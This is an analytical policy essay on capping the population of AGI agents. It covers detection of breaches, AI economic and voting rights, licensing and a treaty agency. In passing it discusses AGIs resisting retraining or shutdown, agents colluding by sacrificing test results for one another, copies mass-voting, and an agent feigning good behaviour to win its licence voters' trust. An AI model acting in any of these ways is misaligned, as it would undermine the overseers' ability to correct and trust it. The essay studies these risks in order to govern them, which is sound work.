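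It makes little difference to the count whether a person or an agent starts a copy. If an agent starts one on a metered chip, the copy still adds to the recorded use, although an operator might at first mistake it for ordinary work. A copy on an unregistered machine isn't counted, whoever started it.

### How large a breach would show

The size of an undetected breach depends heavily on the chips and the model. A 72-chip GB300 system draws about 140 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power around 60 of them once cooling is included. If each system ran 4,100 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the site could run nearly 250,000. Applying Li and Bye's much lower range for top models gives about 4,000 to 22,000. If the site used H100s and ran one agent per chip, it could run about 10,000.

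The table compares possible breaches of a one-million cap. It assumes the regulator has the powers described above, most of which no regulator has yet.

| Breach | Excess agents | Would it show? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered operators exceed their permits by 5% | 50,000 | Probably not, because it is within the measurement error |
| Registered operators exceed their permits by 50% | 500,000 | Yes, with metering and sampled jobs |
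| One hidden 100-megawatt data centre | 40,000 to 2.5 million | Probably, by satellite or power use |
| One hidden data centre just under 10 megawatts | 4,000 to 250,000 | Only through sales records, informants or luck |
| Agents on home computers | Possibly millions, if small models become good enough | No |

If sampling worked as well as assumed here, the regulator would probably detect a breach of 10% or more at registered sites. With the tools available in 2026, it might notice only a breach of a third or more, because it would rely almost entirely on the operator's own account of how much of the computing went to agents.

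Hidden sites matter less under a larger cap. An undetected building with 250,000 agents would add 25% to a population of one million but only 0.25% to one of 100 million. Under a cap of 10,000, the same building could hold 25 times the number permitted worldwide. A very low cap would therefore be the hardest to verify, and verifying it would become harder each year as agents needed less compute.

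## Should AGI agents be members, and who would have a vote?

In Salmi's democracy, AGIs are members of the society that governs them, not only its subjects. The main practical argument for membership is that a cap would work better where inspectors can't reach if the agents had a reason to respect it.

AGI agents could have different degrees of membership. They could have only economic rights, such as owning property and making contracts as a company can, or they could also vote on the rules. The safety argument supports economic rights much more strongly than it supports the right to vote.

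### Something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AGIs should have three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. The argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AGIs are conscious.

Under present law an AGI would belong to its developer. If its goals turned out to differ from the developer's, the developer would want to retrain it or shut it down. The AGI would want to prevent that, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, since it would have no property to lose and would already expect to be retrained or shut down.

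Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other side or ignore it. The human payoff comes first:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. A simple right not to be shut down wouldn't help either, because it would leave humans worse off and AIs would expect them to withdraw it later.

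Small contracts are different because ordinary courts can enforce them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each side values every exchange 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack. For trade to be worth more, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per exchange. That is about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but less than 1% a year if they trade monthly.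 An AGI that expected its developer to retrain it within a year might not be patient enough.

Even patient players could still attack each other, because each side will strike if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AGIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

Once an agent has property, a society can fine it for breaking the cap. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how far a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation may not have harmed anyone yet. If an agent ran 1,000 unlicensed copies for a day and hurt nobody, a fine based only on damage would be zero, even though the agent gained 1,000 days of work.

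Fines deter an agent only if it lasts long enough to pay them and cares about what it loses, and a sub-agent that exists for twenty minutes has no use for savings. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is a list of tentative claims about how people and digital minds might live together. It extends the problem of the twins Anna and Betty to groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal, in which case the law might have to penalise the group's creators instead. This worry has some basis, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack risked their own test results to help the others.

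Trade also has to remain worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in billings. A highly capable AI might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason, provided that it is short of something people don't need, such as AI chips. If it is short of energy, it has to compete with people, who need energy too.

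Copying weakens this argument, because a lawyer who could copy herself for nothing would never need the accountant. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs could save time by copying themselves, so they rely on a shortage of hardware instead. A population cap would create a similar shortage. If permits are scarce, an agent's time is valuable no matter how many chips exist, and nobody needs a permit to stay alive. The two policies may therefore work better together than separately. Salib and Goldstein don't propose a cap, but they oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, since copies could soon outnumber people many times over and upset the incentives to cooperate.

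### If AGIs owned nearly everything

Agents that can earn and save could become very rich. Suppose AGIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while people's grows by 3%. AGIs would own half of all wealth after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. People's wealth would have roughly tripled by then, but they would have little economic power.

Bostrom and Shulman are not very worried about humans holding a small share of resources. They compare giving everything to humans, everything to digital minds that benefit enormously from resources, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They think the last division might be at least 90% as good for ordinary human purposes as having everything, because the total would be so large. Elsewhere they suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. Both figures assume astronomical wealth,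 much of it from space, and the smaller share would be disastrous for humans in an economy of today's size.

Whether people could keep even a small share depends on what AGIs would gain by taking it. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each more than that. If the AGIs' wealth gave them a 90% chance of winning and war would destroy only 5% of resources, they could expect 85.5% from fighting and would have no reason to accept a peace that left people with more than 14.5%.

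Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation breaks down if an AGI can win a conflict with almost no losses and has nothing to gain from trade. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AGIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of their computing. People would have to enforce these duties even as the agents grew steadily richer than them.

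They still conclude that the rights would probably reduce risk, because conflict is almost certain without them in their model. This is the weakest step in the argument. If people could control moderately capable AGIs for another decade without granting rights, letting those AGIs accumulate wealth in the meantime could weaken people's position for little benefit. Economic rights make most sense for agents that people can no longer reliably control but that still stand to lose something in a conflict.

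### The case against personhood

A broad coalition rejects even the economic rights. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 300 organisations. They hold that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design systems that would deserve it.

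Companies get their economic rights from legal personhood, so the clause would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal as well as votes. The signatories also oppose designs that let AI systems replicate themselves, and they want to stop companies from using AI as a "liability shield". Otherwise, a company could put a risky business in an AGI's name and leave victims to sue an agent that has no money.

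*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a critical essay, suggests that concerns about liability and concentrated power are the likely reasons for the clause, though the discussions behind the declaration were private. It proposes placing AIs inside accountable legal structures such as the A-corp. Disclosing the owners helps with liability but does less about concentrated power, because an identified owner can still be very powerful.

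The clause is also awkward if somebody breaks its second half. If a company builds an AGI that deserves personhood, the first half would deny it personhood because of something its developer did. The essay points out that sentience might emerge without anyone intending it, so this could happen even if every developer tried to comply.

Public opinion favours the declaration. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll is good evidence that a law making agents members would be hard to pass now, but voters' views could change if they came to know agents that remembered them for years.

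A narrower idea has political support. The same article reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has outlined a plan for "non-human corporations", while acknowledging that AIs acting on their own judgement would bring real risks.

### Ten million copies at the polls

Some people expect AGIs to have much more than a company's rights. *We May Lose the Exceptionalism of Biological Life*, an expert essay from Imagining the Digital Future, predicts that people will come to see AGIs as "full members of humanity", covered by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration includes equal suffrage and the right to found a family. With both rights, an agent that can copy itself could quickly create many new voters.

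Suppose ten million people and one AGI each have a vote. If the AGI makes ten million copies of itself and each copy also gets a vote, it and its copies hold 10,000,001 of 20,000,001 votes, a majority. Far fewer copies could decide a close election. If people split 52% to 48%, the margin is 400,000 votes, and 400,001 copies voting with the losing side would reverse the result.

Each copy would need to exist only long enough to vote. If that took one minute on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, ten million votes would cost about $333,000, or 3 cents each. About 14,000 chips could run all the copies in a twelve-hour polling day. A cap of one million agents running at one time would not prevent this, because only about 14,000 would be running at once.

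Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But they don't think equal moral status always requires equal political power. For example, the law might limit the power of illegally made copies so that nobody has a reason to make them.

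A cap could solve part of the problem if each permit carried one vote, however many agents used it in turn. One million permits would then give AGIs one million votes out of 11 million. But if AGIs could also vote on the size of the cap, they could use those votes to get more. The table assumes that every person votes and that the AGIs all vote the same way:

| Permits | AGIs' share of the votes | Human support their side needs to win |
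|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9% | just over 45% |
| 2 million | 17% | just over 40% |
| 4 million | 29% | just over 30% |
| 10 million | 50% | a single vote |

If AGIs can vote on the cap, each increase makes the next one easier to pass. AGIs from unrelated lineages might disagree and cancel out one another's votes, but a million instances of one model may well vote alike. The simplest protection is to let only people vote on the cap, even if AGIs can vote on other matters.

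### Four ways to divide the votes

Giving each lineage one vote would remove the reward for copying, because an AGI and its ten million copies would share a single vote. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for this, suggesting that closely related instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what they did years ago.

Giving each lineage one vote fails if people can easily create new lineages. A developer could train a fresh model on an old one's answers, producing different weights with much the same opinions. If the register counted both models as one lineage, it would also group together agents that had worked apart for years and disagreed, and someone would have to decide how they cast their shared vote. Since only a few companies can afford to train leading models, all the world's AGIs might end up with half a dozen votes among millions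 of human ones, which would give them almost no influence.

A fixed share of seats gives AGIs a more substantial voice. If a parliament reserves 10 of its 100 seats for them, copying can't increase that number. But the lineage with the most copies might win all ten seats, so the society would still have to limit each lineage's votes. The AGI members could also decide the outcome whenever two human parties, holding 46 and 44 seats, opposed each other. There is also no obvious way to choose the share, because the same share could look too generous for a thousand agents and unjustly small for a billion.

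With a waiting period, new copies would have to reach a certain age before voting, a little like children. Suppose that age were ten years. If time in storage counted, an AGI could save ten million memory files and start them up a decade later, ready to vote. If each copy had to run continuously on a $2-an-hour chip, the wait would cost about $175,000 per vote, or $1.75 trillion for ten million votes. That would deter nearly everyone at first, but the cost would fall as agents needed less computing.

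Someone could also take over agents that had already qualified to vote. Bostrom and Shulman warn that outsiders may be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. A ten-year-old agent with new goals would stay on the electoral roll unless officials examined its mind before every election.

Letting only people vote avoids all these difficulties, but AGIs could still influence the result by persuading voters. It also lets an electorate that excludes the agents decide what happens to their property. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have secure economic rights, because a government that seized their wealth would lose the benefits of trading with them. However, they also note in a footnote that the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, even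 though this damaged Portugal's trade.

If AGIs can be harmed, a human-only vote also excludes those with the most at stake in a cap on their numbers. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. A governing society could let such advocates speak and bring complaints, but not vote. It could also store the saved states of agents that lost their permits, so that it could restart and compensate them later. Bostrom and Shulman propose this for AIs that people restrict for safety.

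For setting the cap, the best of these arrangements is to let only people vote and to give the agents advocates. An agent wrongly denied the vote could get it later, but a majority made up of copies might never give up its votes. Fixed seats would be worth trying on less important matters once the register could identify lineages reliably.

### Would AGIs want a limit?

AGIs might favour some limits for selfish reasons. The economist Joshua Gans makes the case with the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up taking all the world's resources. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, places this AI in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. He then makes two assumptions:

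- An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI could therefore become more powerful only by switching on a power-seeking offspring. But it would then face the control problem that people face with AI. According to Gans, this problem arises when the new agent has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and any weaker agents hold, and is stronger than its creator. The offspring would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would not switch on the offspring and would make only the paperclips it already could. It might still switch on research AIs, because they would lack the power to take its resources.

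Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could program its offspring to hand the resources back. He thinks the offspring might never be certain that it had enough power, and so would keep gathering more. That is plausible, but a superintelligent designer might find a better way to write the goal. He also accepts that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals, because it then needs no offspring and the paperclip disaster is possible again.

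The argument doesn't extend to exact copies. A copy is no stronger than the original, so one of Gans's three conditions isn't met. Often the copy also has the same interests. If both want to make as many paperclips as possible, it doesn't matter to either which one makes them, and the copy helps make more.

If an AGI's goal is to increase the balance in its own bank account, a copy of it becomes a rival. In Gans's model, the original still has nothing to fear from an equal, but the model rules out coalitions. In reality, a thousand copies might gang up on the original, so a selfish AGI could have good reason to make only a few. Salib and Goldstein cite a separate paper in which Salib argues that AIs may have reasons not to copy themselves. The agents at OpenAI that helped their "peers" did not seem to see one another mainly as rivals, but their behaviour in one test is weak evidence of what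 AGIs with property to protect would do.

AGIs that reasoned as Gans expects might therefore vote to ban more powerful successors and still oppose a cap on copies of themselves. They could be more willing to limit one another's numbers. Suppose ten lineages have 100,000 agents each. If one doubles its numbers, its share of the population rises from 10% to 18%, but if all ten double, each still has 10% and must pay for twice as much computing. All ten could therefore gain from a binding limit, as rival states can from arms control. Each would also gain by secretly exceeding the limit, so they would still need inspectors.

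## What legal form and powers would the body need?

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a data centre, and somebody has to be able to act on what they find. Four kinds of body could do this for a cap on AGI agents:

| Form | Source of authority | Who has to obey | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association | Contracts between companies | Companies that join | Days | Members leave, or a court treats the cap as a cartel |
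| National regulator | A statute | Companies under the country's law | Hours for emergency orders, months or years for new rules | Agents move abroad, or a new government repeals the law |
| Treaty agency | An agreement between states | States, which bind companies through their own laws | Years to set up, then days or weeks | States block action, withdraw or never join |
| Single international developer | A treaty that bans everyone else's development | Everyone in the member states | Years to set up, then minutes for its own agents | One theft, accident or takeover affects everything |

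An industry association could start soonest, because companies already know how many agents they run. But competitors who agree to limit their output usually break competition law in the United States and the European Union. A cap on agents would raise the price of machine labour much as a cap on oil production raises the price of oil, so the companies would probably need an exemption. The association's harshest penalty, expulsion, would also be weak, because an expelled company could then run as many agents as it liked.

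A national regulator can fine companies and shut down data centres. But because agents work over networks, a company could move 500,000 agents from Virginia to another country and keep serving the same American customers. The law would therefore have to cover agents that work for customers in the country as well as those that run there.

A treaty agency can close that gap, but it is slow to set up. The European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority, was set up fairly quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, and it began work in the summer of 1952. If the number of agents grew fourfold a year, one million would become about 23 million in that time.

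### A single developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would still be allowed.

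MAGIC would work in an extremely secure facility with no internet connection. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and move to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its first products would be scientific results, which all members would share. If it later built general-purpose systems that people could control, member states might use them to automate a large part of their economies.

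A population cap would matter most at that last stage, but the proposal doesn't include one. The ban covers only training, so a million agents that each use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be legal as long as their model was trained below the threshold, even though together they would use 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 17 minutes. MAGIC could easily limit its own agents, though, because it alone would hold the most advanced weights and could decide how many instances to start.

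The monopoly that makes this easy is also the main danger. A thief would need to break into only one place, and a government that gained control of MAGIC would face no rival developer. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

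They also leave out how governments would come to accept the ban and which laws would enforce it, and those are most of what a cap on agents needs. They do suggest that the United States and a few other countries pass national bans first and then build the treaty on them. A cap could be introduced in the same order.

### An agency its members can stop

A treaty agency that controlled most of the world's AI chips could become nearly as powerful as MAGIC. Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, is meant to prevent that by giving member states their own means of stopping the agency. The agency would gather the most powerful computing into a few monitored sites and could cut off members that broke the rules. But a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely, even if the agency objected. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre, so the agency would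 build them far from any city.

The 30% figure is only illustrative, but the reasoning behind a minority threshold is sound. Suppose there are ten members. When there is no danger, each has a 10% chance of voting for a shutdown by mistake. When the danger is real, each has only a 50% chance of voting for one, because some members profit from the project. If they decide independently, the results are:

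| Votes needed, out of ten | Chance of a mistaken shutdown | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 38% |

Requiring three votes for a shutdown looks like a good compromise if there are safeguards against abuse. Allies vote together, so a bloc of three could switch off its rivals' agents whenever it wanted an advantage. Members would therefore have to explain a shutdown to independent judges within days, and those who had invented the danger would lose their vote for a time.

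The right to attack is much harder to justify. An attack on a data centre could start a war even if the site were remote, and a state that feared one would have a reason to hide its chips. A cap on agents doesn't need this power, because exceeding it by 5% or even 50% is rarely an emergency that would warrant a missile strike.

The most practical way to run a cap is probably for a treaty agency to set the total number of AGI agents and check the count, while national regulators issue permits and punish companies that break the rules. The regulators could start before the treaty exists, and an industry association could help them write technical standards. The agency would not need to develop or run AGI agents itself.

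### The organs of a working body

The agency would need three separate organs and two standing rules:

- A cap board sets the number of permits each year and adjusts the compute that each one covers.
- An inspectorate, with its own head and budget, measures how many agents are running.
- An appeals panel of judges and technical experts can overturn penalties and order compensation.
- An emergency rule lets the chief inspector freeze an operator's permits at once for 72 hours. The appeals panel must approve any extension.
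- A review rule makes member states reconsider the whole system every three years.

The figures of 72 hours and three years are illustrative, but the separation between the board and the inspectorate is essential. If the same officials set the cap and counted the agents, a large breach would make their decision look bad, and they would have a reason to overlook it.

The emergency rule has to work quickly because agents act quickly. In the attack on Hugging Face, the company locked out the last agents about two days after the mass of them joined in. A board that met once a month could easily have met too late to respond. Freezing permits is also a fairly mild emergency power, since the operator can restart the agents if the inspector was wrong. But it could interrupt a hospital's work, so the rule should exempt some essential services or move them to another operator first.

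The review needs a default in case the members can't agree. If the cap lapsed, as New START's limits did when that treaty expired, any government that wanted unlimited agents could get them by refusing to negotiate. If the cap continued forever, a government that benefited from it could block every change. A reasonable compromise is to extend the old cap one year at a time while talks continue.

*Governance by Design* supports the case for an appeals panel. The paper applies its sixteen-part checklist to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents, and to the services around it, including Moltbook, a social network for agents. It finds that at most 19% of the functions on the list were present. There was some enforcement but no appeals process, which the paper compares to "a city with police but no courts". When a security failure at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million agents' access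 tokens, the people affected had no formal way to seek a remedy.

The paper also warns that a partial system can be worse than none, because enforcement without appeals can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The appeals panel should therefore open on the same day as the inspectorate. The paper also usefully recommends recording each agent's model, operator and skills before it enters a shared network, which would help with limits on lineages. But the checklist comes from a mid-twentieth-century theory of human societies, and the paper calls it an interpretive guide. The OpenClaw findings show that institutions are missing, but they don't show that these sixteen would work.

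### Permits that run out

A permit could be enforced by the chip that runs the agent. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a signed digital licence that names the model, a compute budget, a start and end date, and the rules for use. The chip checks the signature without a network connection and stops the agent when the budget or time runs out, so the regulator doesn't have to find and shut down an agent whose licence has expired. However, the hardware for this exists only as prototypes, and most chips in use today would run an agent without checking for such a licence.

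A compute budget alone would not cap the number of agents running at once. An agent running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. An operator licensed for that total could run one such agent for 24 hours or 24 of them for one hour. To cap the population, the licence would need to limit total FLOP and the maximum FLOP/s.

Chandra and colleagues let the people whom an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. Each person spends credits either to keep the agent running or to halt it. If the people on one side spend c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

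S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who spend 4 credits each have a combined score of (5 × √4)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 credits scores 36. The supporters outscore the objector with 16 fewer credits because the formula favours broad support over wealth. To start the agent, they must also reach a minimum score and beat the objectors by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough to keep it running. The agent's compute can't exceed a safety ceiling set by outside experts, however popular the agent is.

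The formula fails if people can invent identities. If the objector split the 36 credits equally among nine false names, the score would be (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that a reliable identity check already exists. They give agents no credits, so copying an agent doesn't add voters.

The operator also posts a bond. If the agent causes harm, the bond goes to the objectors it harmed, and either side can challenge the finding of harm. In return, the law limits the operator's liability to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. This gives companies a reason to accept the system if operating outside it is expensive. Chandra and colleagues also want a halt to be a pause with a fair review, not an instant permanent shutdown, which supports the 72-hour limit above.

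The paper acknowledges that its model covers only one agent, that any harm the agent causes must be reversible, and that somebody trustworthy has to judge whether harm occurred. The model would suit an agent that allocates a city's electricity, but not a general-purpose chatbot or a weapon. The most serious problem, according to the paper, is that a capable agent could persuade the people who vote on its licence. It could behave perfectly until it had won their trust, or create the appearance of public support.

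For several agents, Chandra and colleagues write that the separate budgets must add up to no more than a common ceiling:

β₁ + β₂ + … ≤ Γ

Here β is one agent's compute and Γ is the ceiling. A fixed ceiling in FLOP/s also limits how many agents can run at once, so it is close to a population cap. But Chandra and colleagues leave the division of the ceiling, and the harm that agents do to one another's users, to future work. The model is therefore more useful for designing the form of a permit than for setting the size of a cap, especially since irreversible harm is one of the main reasons for having a cap.

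### Enforcement

The mildest serious penalty is to withdraw permits. Suppose a company spends a year running 10,000 more agents than its permits allow. At the earlier price of $20,000 per permit, it saves $200 million by not buying permits for them. The regulator could take away 20,000 of its permits for the following year, worth $400 million.

Withdrawing the permits would not be enough to deter cheating if inspectors notice only one such breach in four, because the expected penalty is then $100 million, half of what the company saved. To make cheating unprofitable, the total penalty has to exceed $800 million, so the regulator would need to add a fine of more than $400 million. Better inspection would allow smaller fines, and if inspectors noticed every breach, withdrawing the permits would be enough by itself.

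A company that keeps cheating, or refuses to pay, could lose its compute. Cloud providers would stop renting chips to it, chip makers would stop supplying it, and its licences would expire. This would end the breach instead of only making it expensive, but it would also hurt innocent customers. The regulator should first try what *Governance by Design* calls throttling, such as cutting the company's compute by a tenth each week until it complies.

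Trade measures would apply to states that protect their companies from these penalties. Hausenloy and colleagues would stop exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stay outside the agreement or break its rules. Few other penalties would affect a large country as much, but an export ban would work slowly because the country would keep the chips it already has. The ban would also give the country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, after which the threat would no longer work.

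### Countries outside the agreement

Suppose members own 90% of the world's AI chips and cap their agents at one million. With about 15 million H100 equivalents in the world and one agent on each, nonmembers could run 1.5 million agents, more than the members. The members would have given up most of the benefits of AGI agents without becoming much safer.

The best way to get countries to join is to make membership worth more than staying out. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC give every member a share of its discoveries and profits, and that many countries join the ban while only a few carry out the most sensitive research. Under a cap on agents, the body could offer members permits in proportion to their population and chips that outsiders couldn't buy. Members could also count agents their companies rented abroad toward the cap.

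This may persuade small countries, but it wouldn't be enough for China or the United States, since either could run millions of agents alone. A cap without both of them might still limit harm within the countries that join, such as falling wages, but it couldn't do much about a worldwide danger.

### Capture by developers

AI companies would know more than the agency about their models and have billions of dollars at stake in the size of the cap. They could hire away its best inspectors or persuade the board that the economy needs more agents, as demand once drove American opioid quotas. *Governance by Design* adds that whoever writes the definitions has power over everything that follows. If a company persuaded the agency to count a main agent and its 300 sub-agents as one agent, it could run many more agents under the same cap.

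The paper suggests several voting rules to resist capture, including delays before major changes take effect and a right for dissenters to leave. It also lists ways similar tools have failed: false identities have distorted votes meant to favour broad support, participation has collapsed in systems that reward long commitment, and the rich have kept control where votes depend on money. A public agency with a fixed membership avoids some of these problems but can still rely too much on the companies for information. It needs its own engineers and tests, and a ban of several years on board members taking jobs with the companies.

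The agency would also need funding. *Governance by Design* puts the yearly budget of ICANN, which manages internet domain names, at about $150 million. A 1% fee on a million permits at $20,000 each would raise $200 million, enough for an organisation of that size. But the agency would then earn more by issuing more permits, which would give it a reason to raise the cap. Fixed contributions from member states would avoid this.

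### The danger of the agency itself

An agency that can stop every AGI agent on Earth could threaten to do so. Chandra and colleagues point out that the real authority lies with whoever holds the key that signs the licences. A government that stole the key, or quietly took control of the people who used it, could give its own companies unlimited licences and deny them to everyone else.

The agency could divide the key among nine holders in different countries and require five of them to sign. No single government could then issue licences, although five allied ones could. But if five holders refused to sign, every agent would stop when its licence ran out. Short automatic renewals would give the appeals panel time to settle the dispute.

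The stronger protection is to give the agency little power to abuse. It should be able to stop agents but not run a large fleet, own the leading models or decide what agents may say. This is the best argument for a treaty agency over MAGIC, which would be able to stop everyone else's AI while owning the best AI itself. These limits don't fully answer the fear that effective control requires something like a world government. If the largest members agreed to use permits against a smaller country, a divided key and an appeals panel might only delay them.

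### What laws and agreements contain now

The European Union has the strongest existing powers over general-purpose AI models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. This would deter the breach of 10,000 agents described above, but not a breach of 100,000, which would save the company $2 billion.

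The EU AI Act doesn't limit the number of agents. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also consider how many users the model has. The number of running agents could become another criterion, but meeting it would only bring extra safety duties. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to cap the number of agents across all models. The rules also apply mainly to models on the market, so they might not cover agents that a company runs only for its own research.

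California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state could reasonably ask them to include the number of agents they run. The law couldn't enforce a cap as written, because its maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals the yearly price of only 50 permits. Illinois's audit law also sets no limit on agents, but auditors could check the numbers that companies report.

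The White House accord, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and contains no cap either. The companies could add one, but they would still have to worry about competition law, and any of them could leave when the cap became expensive. The American export rule on rented chips has a numerical threshold, but it is meant to keep chips from rivals, not to limit how many agents anyone runs.

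A worldwide cap would most likely have to come from talks between the United States and China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A limit on how many agents each person may supervise would fit that aim well.

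Neither government has proposed one. According to the same article, President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue could start with something smaller, such as a common way to count running agents and an alert when an unusually large group acts without permission. Even agreeing on definitions may take time, since the subject is "super intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese text.
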